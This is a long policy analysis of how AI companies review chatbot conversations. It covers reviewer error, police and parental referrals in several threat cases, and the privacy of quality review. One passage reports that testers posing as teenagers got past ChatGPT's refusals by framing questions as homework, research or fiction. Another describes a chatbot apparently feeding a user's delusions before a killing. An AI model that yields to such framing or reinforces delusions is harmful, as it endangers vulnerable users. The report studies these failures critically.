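Tone is hard to recognise in writing. In *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger and colleagues, 2005), people sent each other sarcastic and serious statements by voice or email. Senders expected recipients to identify the tone about 78 percent of the time. Recipients were right 73 percent of the time by voice but only 56 percent by email, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

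In a test closer to safety review, Pestian and colleagues (2010) collected 33 notes by people who had died by suicide and 33 imitations by volunteers. Mental health professionals told the two apart 63 percent of the time, psychiatric trainees 49 percent, and the best software 78 percent.

If all four kinds of writing can contain the same sentence, the reader has to rely on other clues, and each kind causes a different problem:

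- A joke depends on the listener knowing that the speaker does not mean it. The Tennessee girl's friends had the teasing to go by, but somebody who saw only her reply did not. With a chatbot there may be no listener at all who shares the joke.
- A diary entry may be a sincere expression of rage or despair. The feeling is real, so a reviewer who looks for sincerity will find it, although many people write such things down to calm themselves and have no intention of acting.
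- Fiction can include a weapon, a target and a timetable, which are the details that make a plan look credible.
- A plan may contain very little violent language, and someone who expects the chatbot to refuse may call it fiction.

Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that researchers who tested ChatGPT with accounts for simulated 13-year-olds often got past its refusals by calling a question homework, research or fiction. Reviewers therefore can't clear a conversation just because the user says it is fiction, but if they ignore that claim altogether, they will wrongly suspect many novelists.

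Before a reviewer opens the conversation, the chatbot could sometimes help by asking the user what they mean. An honest user can clear up a misunderstanding in one sentence, and although a dishonest user can lie, it is harder to tell many consistent lies about a supposed novel than to falsely label the conversation as fiction once.

Trained people often disagree about the same text, as psychologists did when they labelled threats to others for Areias and colleagues. If a company assigns only one reviewer to each case, some outcomes may depend on who that reviewer is. Such disagreement is also part of why the disputed police reports about Claude users are hard to resolve from the transcript alone.

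### Deference, fatigue and unfamiliar language

Reviewers know that software has flagged a conversation, and this biases how they read it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured a similar bias in 27 radiologists, who assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

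A reviewer who has to guess at a stranger's intentions may find it even harder to overrule the software than a radiologist, who has a scan and years of medical training. Companies could hide the risk score until reviewers have recorded their own judgment, but reviewers would still know that the conversations had been flagged as suspicious.

The rarity of harmful cases, by contrast, makes reviewers more likely to miss them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 percent of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Searching an image is different from reading a chat, but anyone who dismisses hundreds of harmless cases in a row is likely to start expecting the next one to be harmless too.

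At five minutes per conversation, each of the 27 full-time readers in the last section's example would open about 480 a week. If only one user in 100 million were planning an attack, a reader would come across a real attacker about once every three weeks. A tired reader could easily miss that conversation, particularly under pressure to work faster. In 2022, eight former Gaggle moderators told The 74, an education news site, that the company put speed ahead of quality.

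Translation errors cause further mistakes. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post in which he had written "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". Human review did not catch the error because the police relied on the same translation. According to Haaretz, no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, and the police released him a few hours later.

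Dialect can mislead even people who speak the language. Sap and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive when told its dialect. Telling a reviewer more about the user might therefore prevent some mistakes, but it might also introduce others. Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993) found that clinicians at a psychiatric emergency department predicted violence better than chance for men but not for women, whose violence they underestimated.

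A reviewer who speaks the user's language, has enough time and is free to disagree with the software can still correct errors that a second filter would repeat. But a company cannot assume that adding a human reviewer will achieve this. If most reviewers approve most flags, it should find out whether the flags are correct or the reviewers are deferring to the software.

### Missed alerts in tests of ChatGPT

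The best public evidence on missed cases comes from testers who posed as teenagers. In October 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group, set up four ChatGPT accounts for simulated 13-year-olds in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. It linked each account to a parent's and waited at least a day. Researchers asked each account the same 30 questions, ten each on eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm, with every question in a new conversation. The group published the test as *Safety Not Found*, and Brinsa describes it in detail.

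The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents had received nothing five days after the test ended. None of the four received an alert about eating disorders, although OpenAI had announced such alerts in August.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) gives the group's summary that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. That is true if one counts conversations, since there were only three alerts in total. But the number of parents who heard nothing is probably a fairer measure, because a parent who has just learned that a child may be suicidal does not need a separate alert for every later question. Parents were warned for two of the four accounts, but a sample of four gives a very imprecise estimate. That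 result would not be surprising if the true share of parents who get a warning in this situation were anywhere between about 7 and 93 percent.

A larger test found even fewer alerts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October by the research arm of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. One set of 450 prompts produced two, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of those prompts warranted a crisis resource, but alerting a parent requires much more concern than showing a helpline number, so OpenAI did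 not necessarily miss 249 of 251 cases.

OpenAI replied that linking two accounts can take several hours because it has to check that the adult is the parent. It said it has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once accounts are linked. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked for more than three hours without an alert. The linking delay is even less likely to explain the lack of alerts in the later test, where the accounts had been linked for at least a day.

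The institute suspected that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. The British and Irish accounts are evidence against the strong version of this theory, since neither had weeks of history. OpenAI may have changed the system between the two tests, or the software may use history as one of several signals.

Outsiders cannot tell which stage failed. The software may not have flagged the conversations, a reviewer may have dismissed them, or the alert may not have been delivered. A reviewer might also have recognised a list of 30 disconnected questions as a test. In some cases, OpenAI may have deliberately sent no alert. It describes its newer alerts, which cover cases such as a ban for violent activity, as narrow and not intended for fiction, gaming or general anger. Narrower alerts cause fewer false alarms for families but miss more teenagers in trouble.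 Neither group of testers measured false alarms, so their results cannot show whether OpenAI has chosen a good balance.

### The missing error rates

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published any of these figures for their reviews of real conversations about violence or self-harm:

- the share of flagged conversations that turn out to be harmless
- the share of dangerous conversations that the software never flags
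- how often reviewers wrongly dismiss a dangerous conversation or escalate a harmless one
- how often two reviewers disagree about the same conversation
- how many contact alerts are false, and how many parents should have received one but did not
- how many referrals concern someone who really intended harm

The existing figures don't measure how often alarms and reviewers are wrong. For example, ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports OpenAI's admission in 2025 that ChatGPT failed to direct people to professional help 9 percent of the time. That is an error rate for the chatbot's replies, and ChatGPT can reply correctly even when nobody notices that the conversation needs review.

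The companies may not know some of these rates. They depend on the police and families to tell them what happened after a referral or an alert, and an attack that never took place leaves no record. But a company knows how many flagged conversations its reviewers dismiss, and it could measure how often reviewers disagree by giving some cases to two of them.

Measuring missed cases is harder because dangerous conversations are rare. Airports have a similar problem with weapons in luggage, so their software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images to check whether screeners notice. A chatbot company could do the same with invented conversations, some dangerous and some only alarming at first sight. Reviewing 100 of them at five minutes each would take a little over eight hours and expose no user's private writing.

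## When should a reviewed conversation go to the police, a relative or a crisis service?

When a reviewer finds a conversation worrying, the company has to decide whether to tell an outsider, and whom. Police officers can search the user's house and take away a gun, but they can also arrest somebody who was only venting. A relative may know at once whether the user meant what they wrote. Crisis line staff can listen to the user, but usually only if the user contacts them.

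### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's software flagged the future attacker's ChatGPT conversations several times in June 2025, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy policy brief by Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes. The Wall Street Journal first reported that the messages mentioned gun violence, as BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* recounts.

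The account then went to human reviewers. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but did not refer it to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Employees had discussed what to do, according to Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*.

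On February 10, 2026, the account's owner killed eight people. After the police named her, OpenAI found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. OpenAI then gave the police that account too.

In the February 26 letter, O'Leary said OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible and would refer the June account if it found it today. She said work on the criteria went back "several months", so OpenAI may well have loosened them before the attack without rechecking accounts it had cleared under the old ones. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer questions about when the change took effect.

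Solomon later said that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had agreed to check previously flagged cases against the new standard. A company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit. Any company that lowers its threshold should recheck at least the accounts it banned over violence, since they may include people the new rule is meant to catch. It could start with the reviewers' notes and reopen conversations only where the notes leave real doubt.

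Altman apologised to the town in April, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. The original decision is still hard to judge. When BetaKit reported on Solomon's call with Altman, OpenAI had not shown the conversations to the public or the Canadian government. If the conversations contained no plan, the reviewers may have correctly applied a bad rule. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the attack could have been prevented. A referral would have given the police about eight months to act, but their options would have depended partly on messages that few people have seen.

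### Four users whom companies reported

In Florida, a 30-year-old woman told Claude at 5:10 a.m. on September 26 that she was about to shoot up the local sheriff's office. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next night, she wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) takes these messages from coverage of the arrest report. According to that report, Anthropic's reviewers read the messages after they were flagged, then alerted law enforcement.

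Deputies arrested her at home without incident. According to the sheriff, she later said she used AI like a diary. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that court records list a felony charge from September 30, four days after the first message, and that the court set her arraignment for November 2. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

The Florida statute behind the charge covers threats sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person" (quoted in McArthur, 2022, *Felony or free speech*). A message to Claude might qualify, partly because Anthropic has people who can read it, though a paper diary kept in a drawer would not obviously do so. A review system meant to prevent harm could therefore help turn a private outburst into a crime. McArthur also found that police in the same county had used the law to arrest at least two dozen children since the start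 of 2020, so a company that refers a user there should expect police to do more than check on the user's welfare.

In the San Francisco case, a man told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned him. He told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking. He had not been arrested or charged as of September 4, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*.

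More than three days passed between the message and the call. That was slow if Anthropic thought he might attack at any moment; otherwise, the danger was hardly imminent. The public account does not show when a reviewer first opened the conversation, so the delay may have come from the wait for a reviewer rather than from deciding whether to call.

In a more recent threat to Anthropic, a man in his 40s near Seoul told Claude in November that he would blow up the company's California headquarters, apparently as a joke after Claude's answers frustrated him. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) cites local reports that Anthropic sent his message and user information to the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police. Officers went to his home on December 2, with a tactical unit in case of an emergency. They found no hazardous materials and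 closed the case.

The fourth user, a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, is accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo, relying on a news report that cites the BBC, says OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt.

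OpenAI cites the Brazilian case as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. It says it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but does not separate threats against particular people from broader plots. The Brazilian case probably isn't among them, because 54 days before August 13 is June 20, in the second quarter. OpenAI's other example is a cyberstalking case in Florida. Two cases can show that some referrals involve people who may be dangerous, but not how many of the others do.

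Based on this total, OpenAI approaches the authorities about possible violence roughly 14 times as often as they approach it in an emergency. It lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, or about 14 a quarter. Anthropic's figures are less informative because its report on government requests for late 2025, which lists no emergency requests, leaves out referrals the company makes on its own. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) notes this omission, quoting Tom's Hardware.

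### What the imminence test protects and what it misses

Requiring imminent danger protects users in two ways. It screens out a lot of venting and fantasy, because someone who has chosen a day has usually gone further towards acting than someone who is just furious. It also keeps the police as a last resort. If an attack is months away, a friend, a doctor or the user's own second thoughts may still prevent it.

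That second justification is weaker for a chatbot company than for a therapist. A therapist who decides that a threat is not imminent can see the patient again next week and reconsider. Once OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account, no later message on that account could meet the test. OpenAI might have noticed something on the second account, but it did not know whose account that was. Waiting for clearer evidence makes sense only if somebody will be able to see it. Before a company bans a user over violence, it should ask whether the danger is likely to grow once it can no longer see the user's messages.

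The test can also miss a later attack even when reviewers apply it correctly. The Tumbler Ridge attack came about eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right in June that nothing was imminent.

OpenAI's newer criteria can be met even if the user never mentions a target, means or timing. As written, this mainly changes what evidence reviewers can use, since they must still find a danger of imminent violence. However, O'Leary's letter refers to a "potential risk of imminent violence", which sounds easier to meet than an imminent risk. Without those details, reviewers also have to rely more on their impression of the person, and research on clinicians suggests that even trained people often get such judgments wrong.

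As an invented example, suppose staff investigate 1,000 users who have written about violence in a worrying way, and 10 of them will go on to attack someone. Four of those 10 have stated a target, a weapon and a date, and so have 20 of the 990 harmless users. If the company requires all three details, it refers 24 people to the police, of whom 1 in 6 is dangerous. If reviewers may infer the danger from other signs, they might recognise 8 of the 10 attackers but also suspect 150 harmless users, so about 1 in 20 referrals would be correct. Under this looser rule, the company would report four more attackers and 130 more harmless people.

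Whether that is acceptable depends heavily on what the police do next. A short conversation at the door is a small burden to impose for a chance to stop a killing. A raid by a tactical unit or 54 days in custody is a much larger one, and a company that refers someone abroad through the FBI has little influence over how the police respond. It can at least tell them why it has doubts, for example that the user seemed to be joking.

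### Does an exception for concrete preparations work?

Cheon and colleagues propose a middle course in which a company would normally wait until danger is imminent. It may refer a user earlier if the means and preparations are concrete and a human reviewer has confirmed that the user intends to attack and could realistically do so. The table applies this exception to what is publicly known about the five cases.

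| Case | Target | Means or preparation | Timing | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | Not public | References to gun violence | Nothing imminent, according to OpenAI | Probably not |
| Florida | Sheriff's office | Said she had a new gun | Immediate | Not needed |
| San Francisco | Anthropic's chief executive | Said he had bought a rifle | None reported | Yes, if the reviewer believed him |
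| South Korea | Anthropic's headquarters | None reported | None reported | No |
| Brazil | His son and police officers | Plans discussed over two months | None reported | Depends on what the plans contained |

The exception for concrete preparations would probably not have led to a referral in the case that prompted the debate. If OpenAI's reviewers saw no credible planning, they are unlikely to have seen such preparations. OpenAI says it would refer the account under its current criteria, so those criteria must be broader than Cheon and colleagues would allow. People who want companies to report similar users in future have to accept referrals based on less specific evidence than a purchase or a plan.

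In the San Francisco case, the exception would have allowed a report to the police over what the user calls a joke. The reviewer could see only his claim to have bought a rifle, which anyone could type and which is hard to check. "Confirmed" should therefore require more than the claim itself. A reviewer can look for details that fit together, such as questions about ammunition or the target's movements, and for signs that the user was just trying to provoke the chatbot. If the reviewer finds neither, a named target and a claimed rifle probably still justify a call to the police, because several people could die if a real threat is dismissed.

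The Florida woman would also have been referred under the strict test. Her messages included a target, a weapon and a time, and no reviewer could have known that she regarded them as a diary. The referral seems justified on what she wrote. Whether she deserves a felony conviction is a separate question, because a message can be alarming enough to warrant a visit without being a crime that warrants prison. Cheon and colleagues therefore want the state to control separately whether prosecutors can use a referred chat to punish its author.

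The South Korean referral is the hardest to defend. As reported, it involved an angry remark about a building on the other side of the Pacific, with no sign of explosives or travel plans. Anthropic may have seen more than the press did. If not, a warning or a question from Claude about what the man meant would have been a better response.

### What the police should receive

In San Francisco, Anthropic reported the man to the police but refused to show them his messages, citing an internal policy, according to Daniel Boguslaw in The American Prospect. The refusal kept his conversation partly private, but officers had only the company's summary, which was that he meant to kill everyone at Anthropic, and could not check it against his words.

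The Brazilian farmer's lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client typed and left out ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because a violent sentence reads differently if the chatbot had just asked for the next scene of a story than if it had been encouraging the user. A rule that companies should share as little as possible can make a referral less accurate if they leave out this kind of context.

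A better rule would be to hand over the messages that justify the referral and the surrounding replies, but require a warrant for the rest of the user's history. The police could then judge the threat for themselves without getting months of unrelated conversation.

Anthropic also had a stake in two of the three referrals described here. It has reason to worry, since days after the August messages, security guards stopped a man in its lobby who said an executive would be killed. Boguslaw reports that Anthropic tracks worrying behaviour through a "person-of-interest process" and that its security staff also follow protests. A company should not have a lower threshold for referring threats against its own staff than for referring threats against a sheriff or a child. It would help if somebody outside the team that protects the executives made the final decision, and if chats that fall short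 of the threshold never reached that team.

### Why self-harm is different

OpenAI may send a conversation to reviewers, and then to the police, when a user seems likely to hurt someone else. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reports that ChatGPT tries to steer users who seem suicidal towards help. According to OpenAI, the chatbot offers local crisis lines, encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases tells them to seek emergency help. None of these steps requires OpenAI to pass the conversation to a crisis service.

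One reason for the difference is that the chatbot can offer help directly to a suicidal user, who can accept it, whereas the target of a planned attack usually doesn't know about the danger. Adults are also entitled to more say over risks to themselves than over risks to other people.

Police visits can make things worse, too. An officer in Ohio took a Facebook user to hospital although she denied being suicidal, and may have frightened someone who was in no danger. If 1.35 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning on ChatGPT, reporting even 1 percent of them would also mean 13,500 referrals a week, compared with about 15 a week for violence.

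This approach stops working once the user can no longer act on the advice. If someone writes that they have taken an overdose and then stops replying, a helpline number is of little use, and the company should try to send an ambulance if it can locate them. American law would generally allow the company to alert a public emergency service, since the emergency exception covers danger to the user.

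Some users are a danger both to themselves and to someone else. Futurism describes a ChatGPT user who believed that the elderly mother he lived with was spying on him and trying to poison him. He killed her and then himself. A reviewer who treated such a conversation only as a mental health problem would overlook the person most at risk. When a distressed user fixates on someone as an enemy, the company should assess the case as a possible threat to others, even if the user has not described a plan.

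### Telling a parent or a trusted contact

A relative can often ask the user what is wrong and stay to listen, which neither a reviewer nor a police officer can do. ChatGPT's contact alerts go to parents by email, text message, push notification or all three, after a trained reviewer has checked the case. Parents receive only the information OpenAI thinks they need to help keep the teenager safe, not the conversation itself.

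Having a person check the alert seems right, despite the delay. A false alarm about suicide can frighten a family, and a teenager who has to explain a song lyric or a short story to worried parents may not confide in anyone next time. Withholding the text from parents is also reasonable, because they don't need a transcript to talk with their child. The police do need the exact words, because they may have to decide whether to use force.

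However, a teenager may be in distress because a parent is violent, and alerting that parent could put the child in more danger. Reviewers should check for this before sending an alert, and should be able to choose a crisis service or child protection agency instead. The same check matters for adults, because a relative may be the person the user fears, as the user's mother was in the case that Futurism describes.

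When OpenAI announced trusted contact, a version of its parental alerts for adults, it did not specify who would review the alerts or what the contact would learn. The safeguards for parental alerts would suit adults too. A trained reviewer would check each alert, and the contact would learn only that the user may need help.

This alert has a stronger moral basis than most disclosures because the user chooses in advance who will be told, and can do so while well. But a contact chosen two years ago may now be a former partner, so companies should ask users from time to time whether their choice is still right. The people most in need of an alert may also have nobody to name.

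Alerting a relative is less suitable when someone is planning an attack. A parent might talk a teenager out of it or lock away a gun, but might also refuse to believe the warning, or confront the teenager and speed up the attack. If a case meets the threshold for the police, telling a relative should not replace a police referral. Below that threshold, telling a relative may be the best option, particularly for a teenager who is angry and isolated but has made no plan.

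### Warnings, limits and bans

Most worrying conversations will not justify telling anyone. The mildest response is a warning, which does little harm to the user and gives an honest one the chance to explain a joke or a story. But it also gives a dishonest user reason to be more careful.

ChatGPT can withhold help with an attack without ending the conversation. OpenAI said in October that ChatGPT would soon give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and give teenagers less practical information about weapons, even without any sign of violent intent, as Rijo reports. It would also be able to end a chat if the user kept fixating on hurting another person. Ending a chat might interrupt dangerous thinking, but it could also feel like rejection to someone who has nobody else to talk to, so ChatGPT should offer a way to reach human help before doing so.

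A ban stops the product from helping with an attack, at least on that account. OpenAI says it has "a zero-tolerance policy" for using its tools to assist in violence, which is reasonable when the user is asking for practical help. But a ban does very little to protect the intended victim, because the user still has the same grievance and perhaps the same gun. The user can also open another account or move to another company's chatbot. In Tumbler Ridge, the user returned to ChatGPT after the ban.

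A company shouldn't treat a ban as the safe middle option between doing nothing and calling the police. If the user has asked for help with an attack, the company should decide on the ban and the referral together and, if it chooses only one, record why. If the user has only vented, keeping the account open with limits may be safer, because the software can then detect if anger turns into preparation. This means more scanning of someone who may be harmless, so the extra scanning should end after a fixed period unless something new appears.

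### Should companies report earlier?

After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian politicians wanted companies to go to the police sooner. Federal ministers said they were "disappointed" by their first meeting with OpenAI, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would step in if the company did not change. Eby called for a national minimum threshold for reporting, saying companies "cannot be trusted to set their own". OpenAI agreed to set up a direct contact with the Canadian police. Solomon said the company would also look at how to involve Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and policing when it reviews high-risk cases in the country.

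Eby is right that the public has a stake in where the threshold lies. Companies that set it themselves also have a stronger incentive to report than to stay silent. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who points out that a company faces significant liability if it stays silent and a crime follows. Goldman expects growing pressure on AI companies to "over-disclose", even though they know that some of the people they report should not be targets. Users who are wrongly reported have far less power to push back. A public standard could therefore protect users as well as victims if it says when a company should not report.

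Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes lower thresholds. Geist argues that if the standard is too low, users could face police investigations or worse over what they write in private, and the same logic would extend to emails, text messages and stored documents. Geist would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. Geist would start by requiring companies to publish their standards and the number of people they report. Bill C-34 would require some of this.

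The technology commentator Amber Mac criticized the comparison with email because chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. This is a good reason to hold a company responsible for what its chatbot says to an angry user, but a weaker reason to report the user. Talking to a persuasive chatbot doesn't make the user more likely to be dangerous unless the chatbot has encouraged the violence.

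Geist accepts that if company standards prove too strict, the government should help develop uniform ones that better balance safety and privacy, so Geist and Eby now disagree mostly about how low the threshold should be. That is hard to settle while nobody outside the companies knows how many referrals turn out to be right. It seems sensible to require disclosure first and set a legal minimum once there are results to base it on, though another attack could happen in the meantime.

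Owen and Hayes would begin with product design. In their Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy brief, they warn that putting reporting first raises privacy and constitutional concerns and neglects decisions companies make much earlier. They call for mandatory risk assessments, published plans to reduce the risks, age-appropriate design and an independent regulator. These measures would also help with users the software never flags, without requiring anyone to read a private conversation. A chatbot that reliably declines to help plan an attack and does not feed a user's delusions should leave reviewers with fewer people to report. But some users will still describe a real plan to a well-designed chatbot, so the company will still need a rule for when to call the police.

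## May conversations be read to check the AI rather than the user?

A company that wants its chatbot to stop feeding delusions or helping with attacks has to find out when that happens, and one way is to have people read real conversations. These quality reviewers don't suspect the user of anything or need to know who the user is, and they usually need only a sample of chats. The benefit goes mostly to people who use later versions of the chatbot.

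### Which conditions change

Quality review, unlike safety review, can depend on users' consent. If a user refuses, the company can read someone else's chat instead, and no one's life is at risk if a particular chat goes unread, so the refusal should be final.

| Condition | Looking for a dangerous user | Checking the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Can't depend on it | Needed from each user |
| Identity | Hidden at first, but the company can restore it for a referral | Removed before anyone reads |
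| Serious harm | Required | Not required |
| Imminence and target | Useful in triage, and important for referral | Irrelevant |
| Question to answer | What does the user intend? | Are the chatbot's replies good? |

Companies often treat users as having consented unless they change a setting. This default gives a more representative sample of conversations, and every user benefits from the resulting improvements. But many people never open the settings, and users who don't know that people read chats haven't meaningfully agreed to it. It seems right to ask users before a person reads their conversations.

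A quality reviewer who comes across what looks like a real threat should pass it to the safety team, which would apply its own conditions. If the company wants to be able to identify the user in such cases, it can replace the user's name with a code that only the safety team can reverse. It should explain this when it asks for consent, since agreeing to help improve a chatbot is different from agreeing to an investigation.

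### How many chats does a company need?

If a chatbot flatters users in 10 percent of conversations, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will usually give an estimate within two percentage points of the true figure, whether the service has a million users or a billion. Reading the sample takes about 170 hours at ten minutes per conversation.

Finding rare faults requires reading more conversations. A company that reads 3,000 random conversations without finding a particular fault can be about 95 percent confident that it affects fewer than 1 in 1,000. With 1.2 billion conversations a week, the fault could still affect more than a million each week. Software can pick out conversations more likely to contain the fault, but these may well come from users in distress, for whom having a stranger read their conversations is most intrusive.

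Training a model also takes much more reading than measuring its faults. The hundreds of contractors Cox describes are helping to train ChatGPT. If 300 people each read six chats an hour, they would read 72,000 in a 40-hour week. Two users allege in a proposed class action that outside companies have reviewed millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The argument that a small sample is enough does not justify reading so many chats.

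Much of the work of checking an AI's responses doesn't seem to need private conversations. Nieman Lab describes a freelancer who rates anonymised chats from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT. If a user asked for a cover letter, for example, the freelancer checks that it has the right tone and mentions the experience the job requires. A company could pay people to make up requests like that.

### What the companies do now

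The table below covers personal accounts and draws mainly on the current help pages and privacy notices of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Provider | Who reads for quality | Separated from the account? | How to opt out | If the user sends feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Reviewers, including outside contractors | Yes, before contractors get the chat | Turn off Keep Activity or use a temporary chat | With Keep Activity off, Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats |
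| OpenAI | Authorised staff and outside contractors | Yes | Turn off training or use a temporary chat | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out |
| Anthropic | A small number of staff involved in training | Yes | Turn off model improvement or use an incognito chat | Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to 5 years |

The entries on feedback for OpenAI and Anthropic come from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and an Anthropic page. Someone who clicks thumbs-down on one bad reply may not expect to send the company everything that came before it. A fairer design would show users what they are about to send and let them remove parts of it.

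It is less clear whether Anthropic's users have to opt in or opt out. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's human review covers users who switch the setting on. But the privacy policy clause that ConductAtlas reproduces allows Anthropic to use chats for training unless the user opts out. Anthropic's exception for flagged conversations still applies, so a false positive can override a user's choice. For example, a novelist's chats may be used in Anthropic's research despite an opt-out if software mistakes a murder scene for a plan to kill someone.

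Separating a chat from the user's account protects the user but makes the chat harder to delete. This is why deleting a Gemini chat does not remove a copy that contractors have already reviewed. Companies should therefore wait a few days before passing a chat to reviewers, so that users have time to delete it first.

OpenAI only partly separates checking the AI from looking at the user. Constantin reports that contractors can see a summary of details ChatGPT has saved from the user's earlier chats. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and roughly where they live. A reviewer may need some of this to judge whether a personalised reply was appropriate, but most replies can be graded without it.

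Privacy Filter, the model OpenAI uses to strip out personal details, can miss uncommon identifiers, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*. OpenAI describes it as "not an anonymization tool". Even a filter that removed every name and address might leave enough detail to identify a user, such as the only dentist on a small island who mentions going through a divorce.

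Access controls matter as well, because a reviewer may be curious or malicious. OpenAI says it logs all access to user content, but logs help only if somebody checks them. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had watched thousands of videos from female customers' cameras in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms, until a colleague noticed.

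### What happened with voice assistants

In 2019, journalists revealed that the makers of voice assistants had people listen to recordings. Smith (2025) recounts several cases in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*. Amazon had thousands of workers reviewing and transcribing Alexa clips. Apple's contractors regularly heard highly sensitive material from Siri users, and the company had no specific procedures for dealing with it. Microsoft's contractors often heard children whose Xbox consoles had started recording by accident.

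The Belgian broadcaster VRT listened to more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings and found that 153 had started without the activation command. Its reporters also traced some of the speakers from addresses and other details in the audio, even though Google had removed the account names.

Google said its reviewers heard only about 0.2 percent of recordings, and Apple put the figure for Siri at less than 1 percent. These figures did little to reassure the public. Sampling reduces how many people are overheard, but it doesn't protect the privacy of those whose recordings are selected, such as a couple recorded during an argument.

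Apple suspended the programme, apologised, and restarted it only for users who opted in, with its own employees as listeners. Google paused its reviews and asked users to confirm they wanted to take part. Amazon added a way to opt out. Apple later agreed to pay $95 million to settle a class action over Siri recordings, and Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million over its Assistant. Both companies denied wrongdoing. Because the lawsuits centred on accidental recordings, the settlements don't establish that reviewing deliberate requests is illegal.

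Google still applies the stricter rule to audio. By default, it does not use audio from Gemini to improve its services. But if Keep Activity is on, it does use typed chats and transcripts of spoken conversations. If a user tells Gemini about an illness, the recording is therefore better protected than the words, although the words are usually more private.

### What contractors have seen since

Meta faced similar complaints over its chatbot in 2025. Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* reports that four contract workers told Business Insider they repeatedly saw users' names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that two had seen selfies. It adds that the workers found unredacted personal data more often on Meta's projects than on comparable ones for other companies. Meta replied that it limits what contractors see, but that those working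 on personalisation may have access to some personal information.

BBC News' *Regulator contacts Meta over workers watching intimate AI glasses videos* quotes Meta telling British users that its review of their AI interactions may be "automated or manual (human)". In November 2025, PolitiFact reported that Meta, unlike Google and LinkedIn, gave users no way to decline its AI tool. PolitiFact was comparing AI features in general, but if users can't refuse human review either, Meta's policy fails the main condition for quality review.

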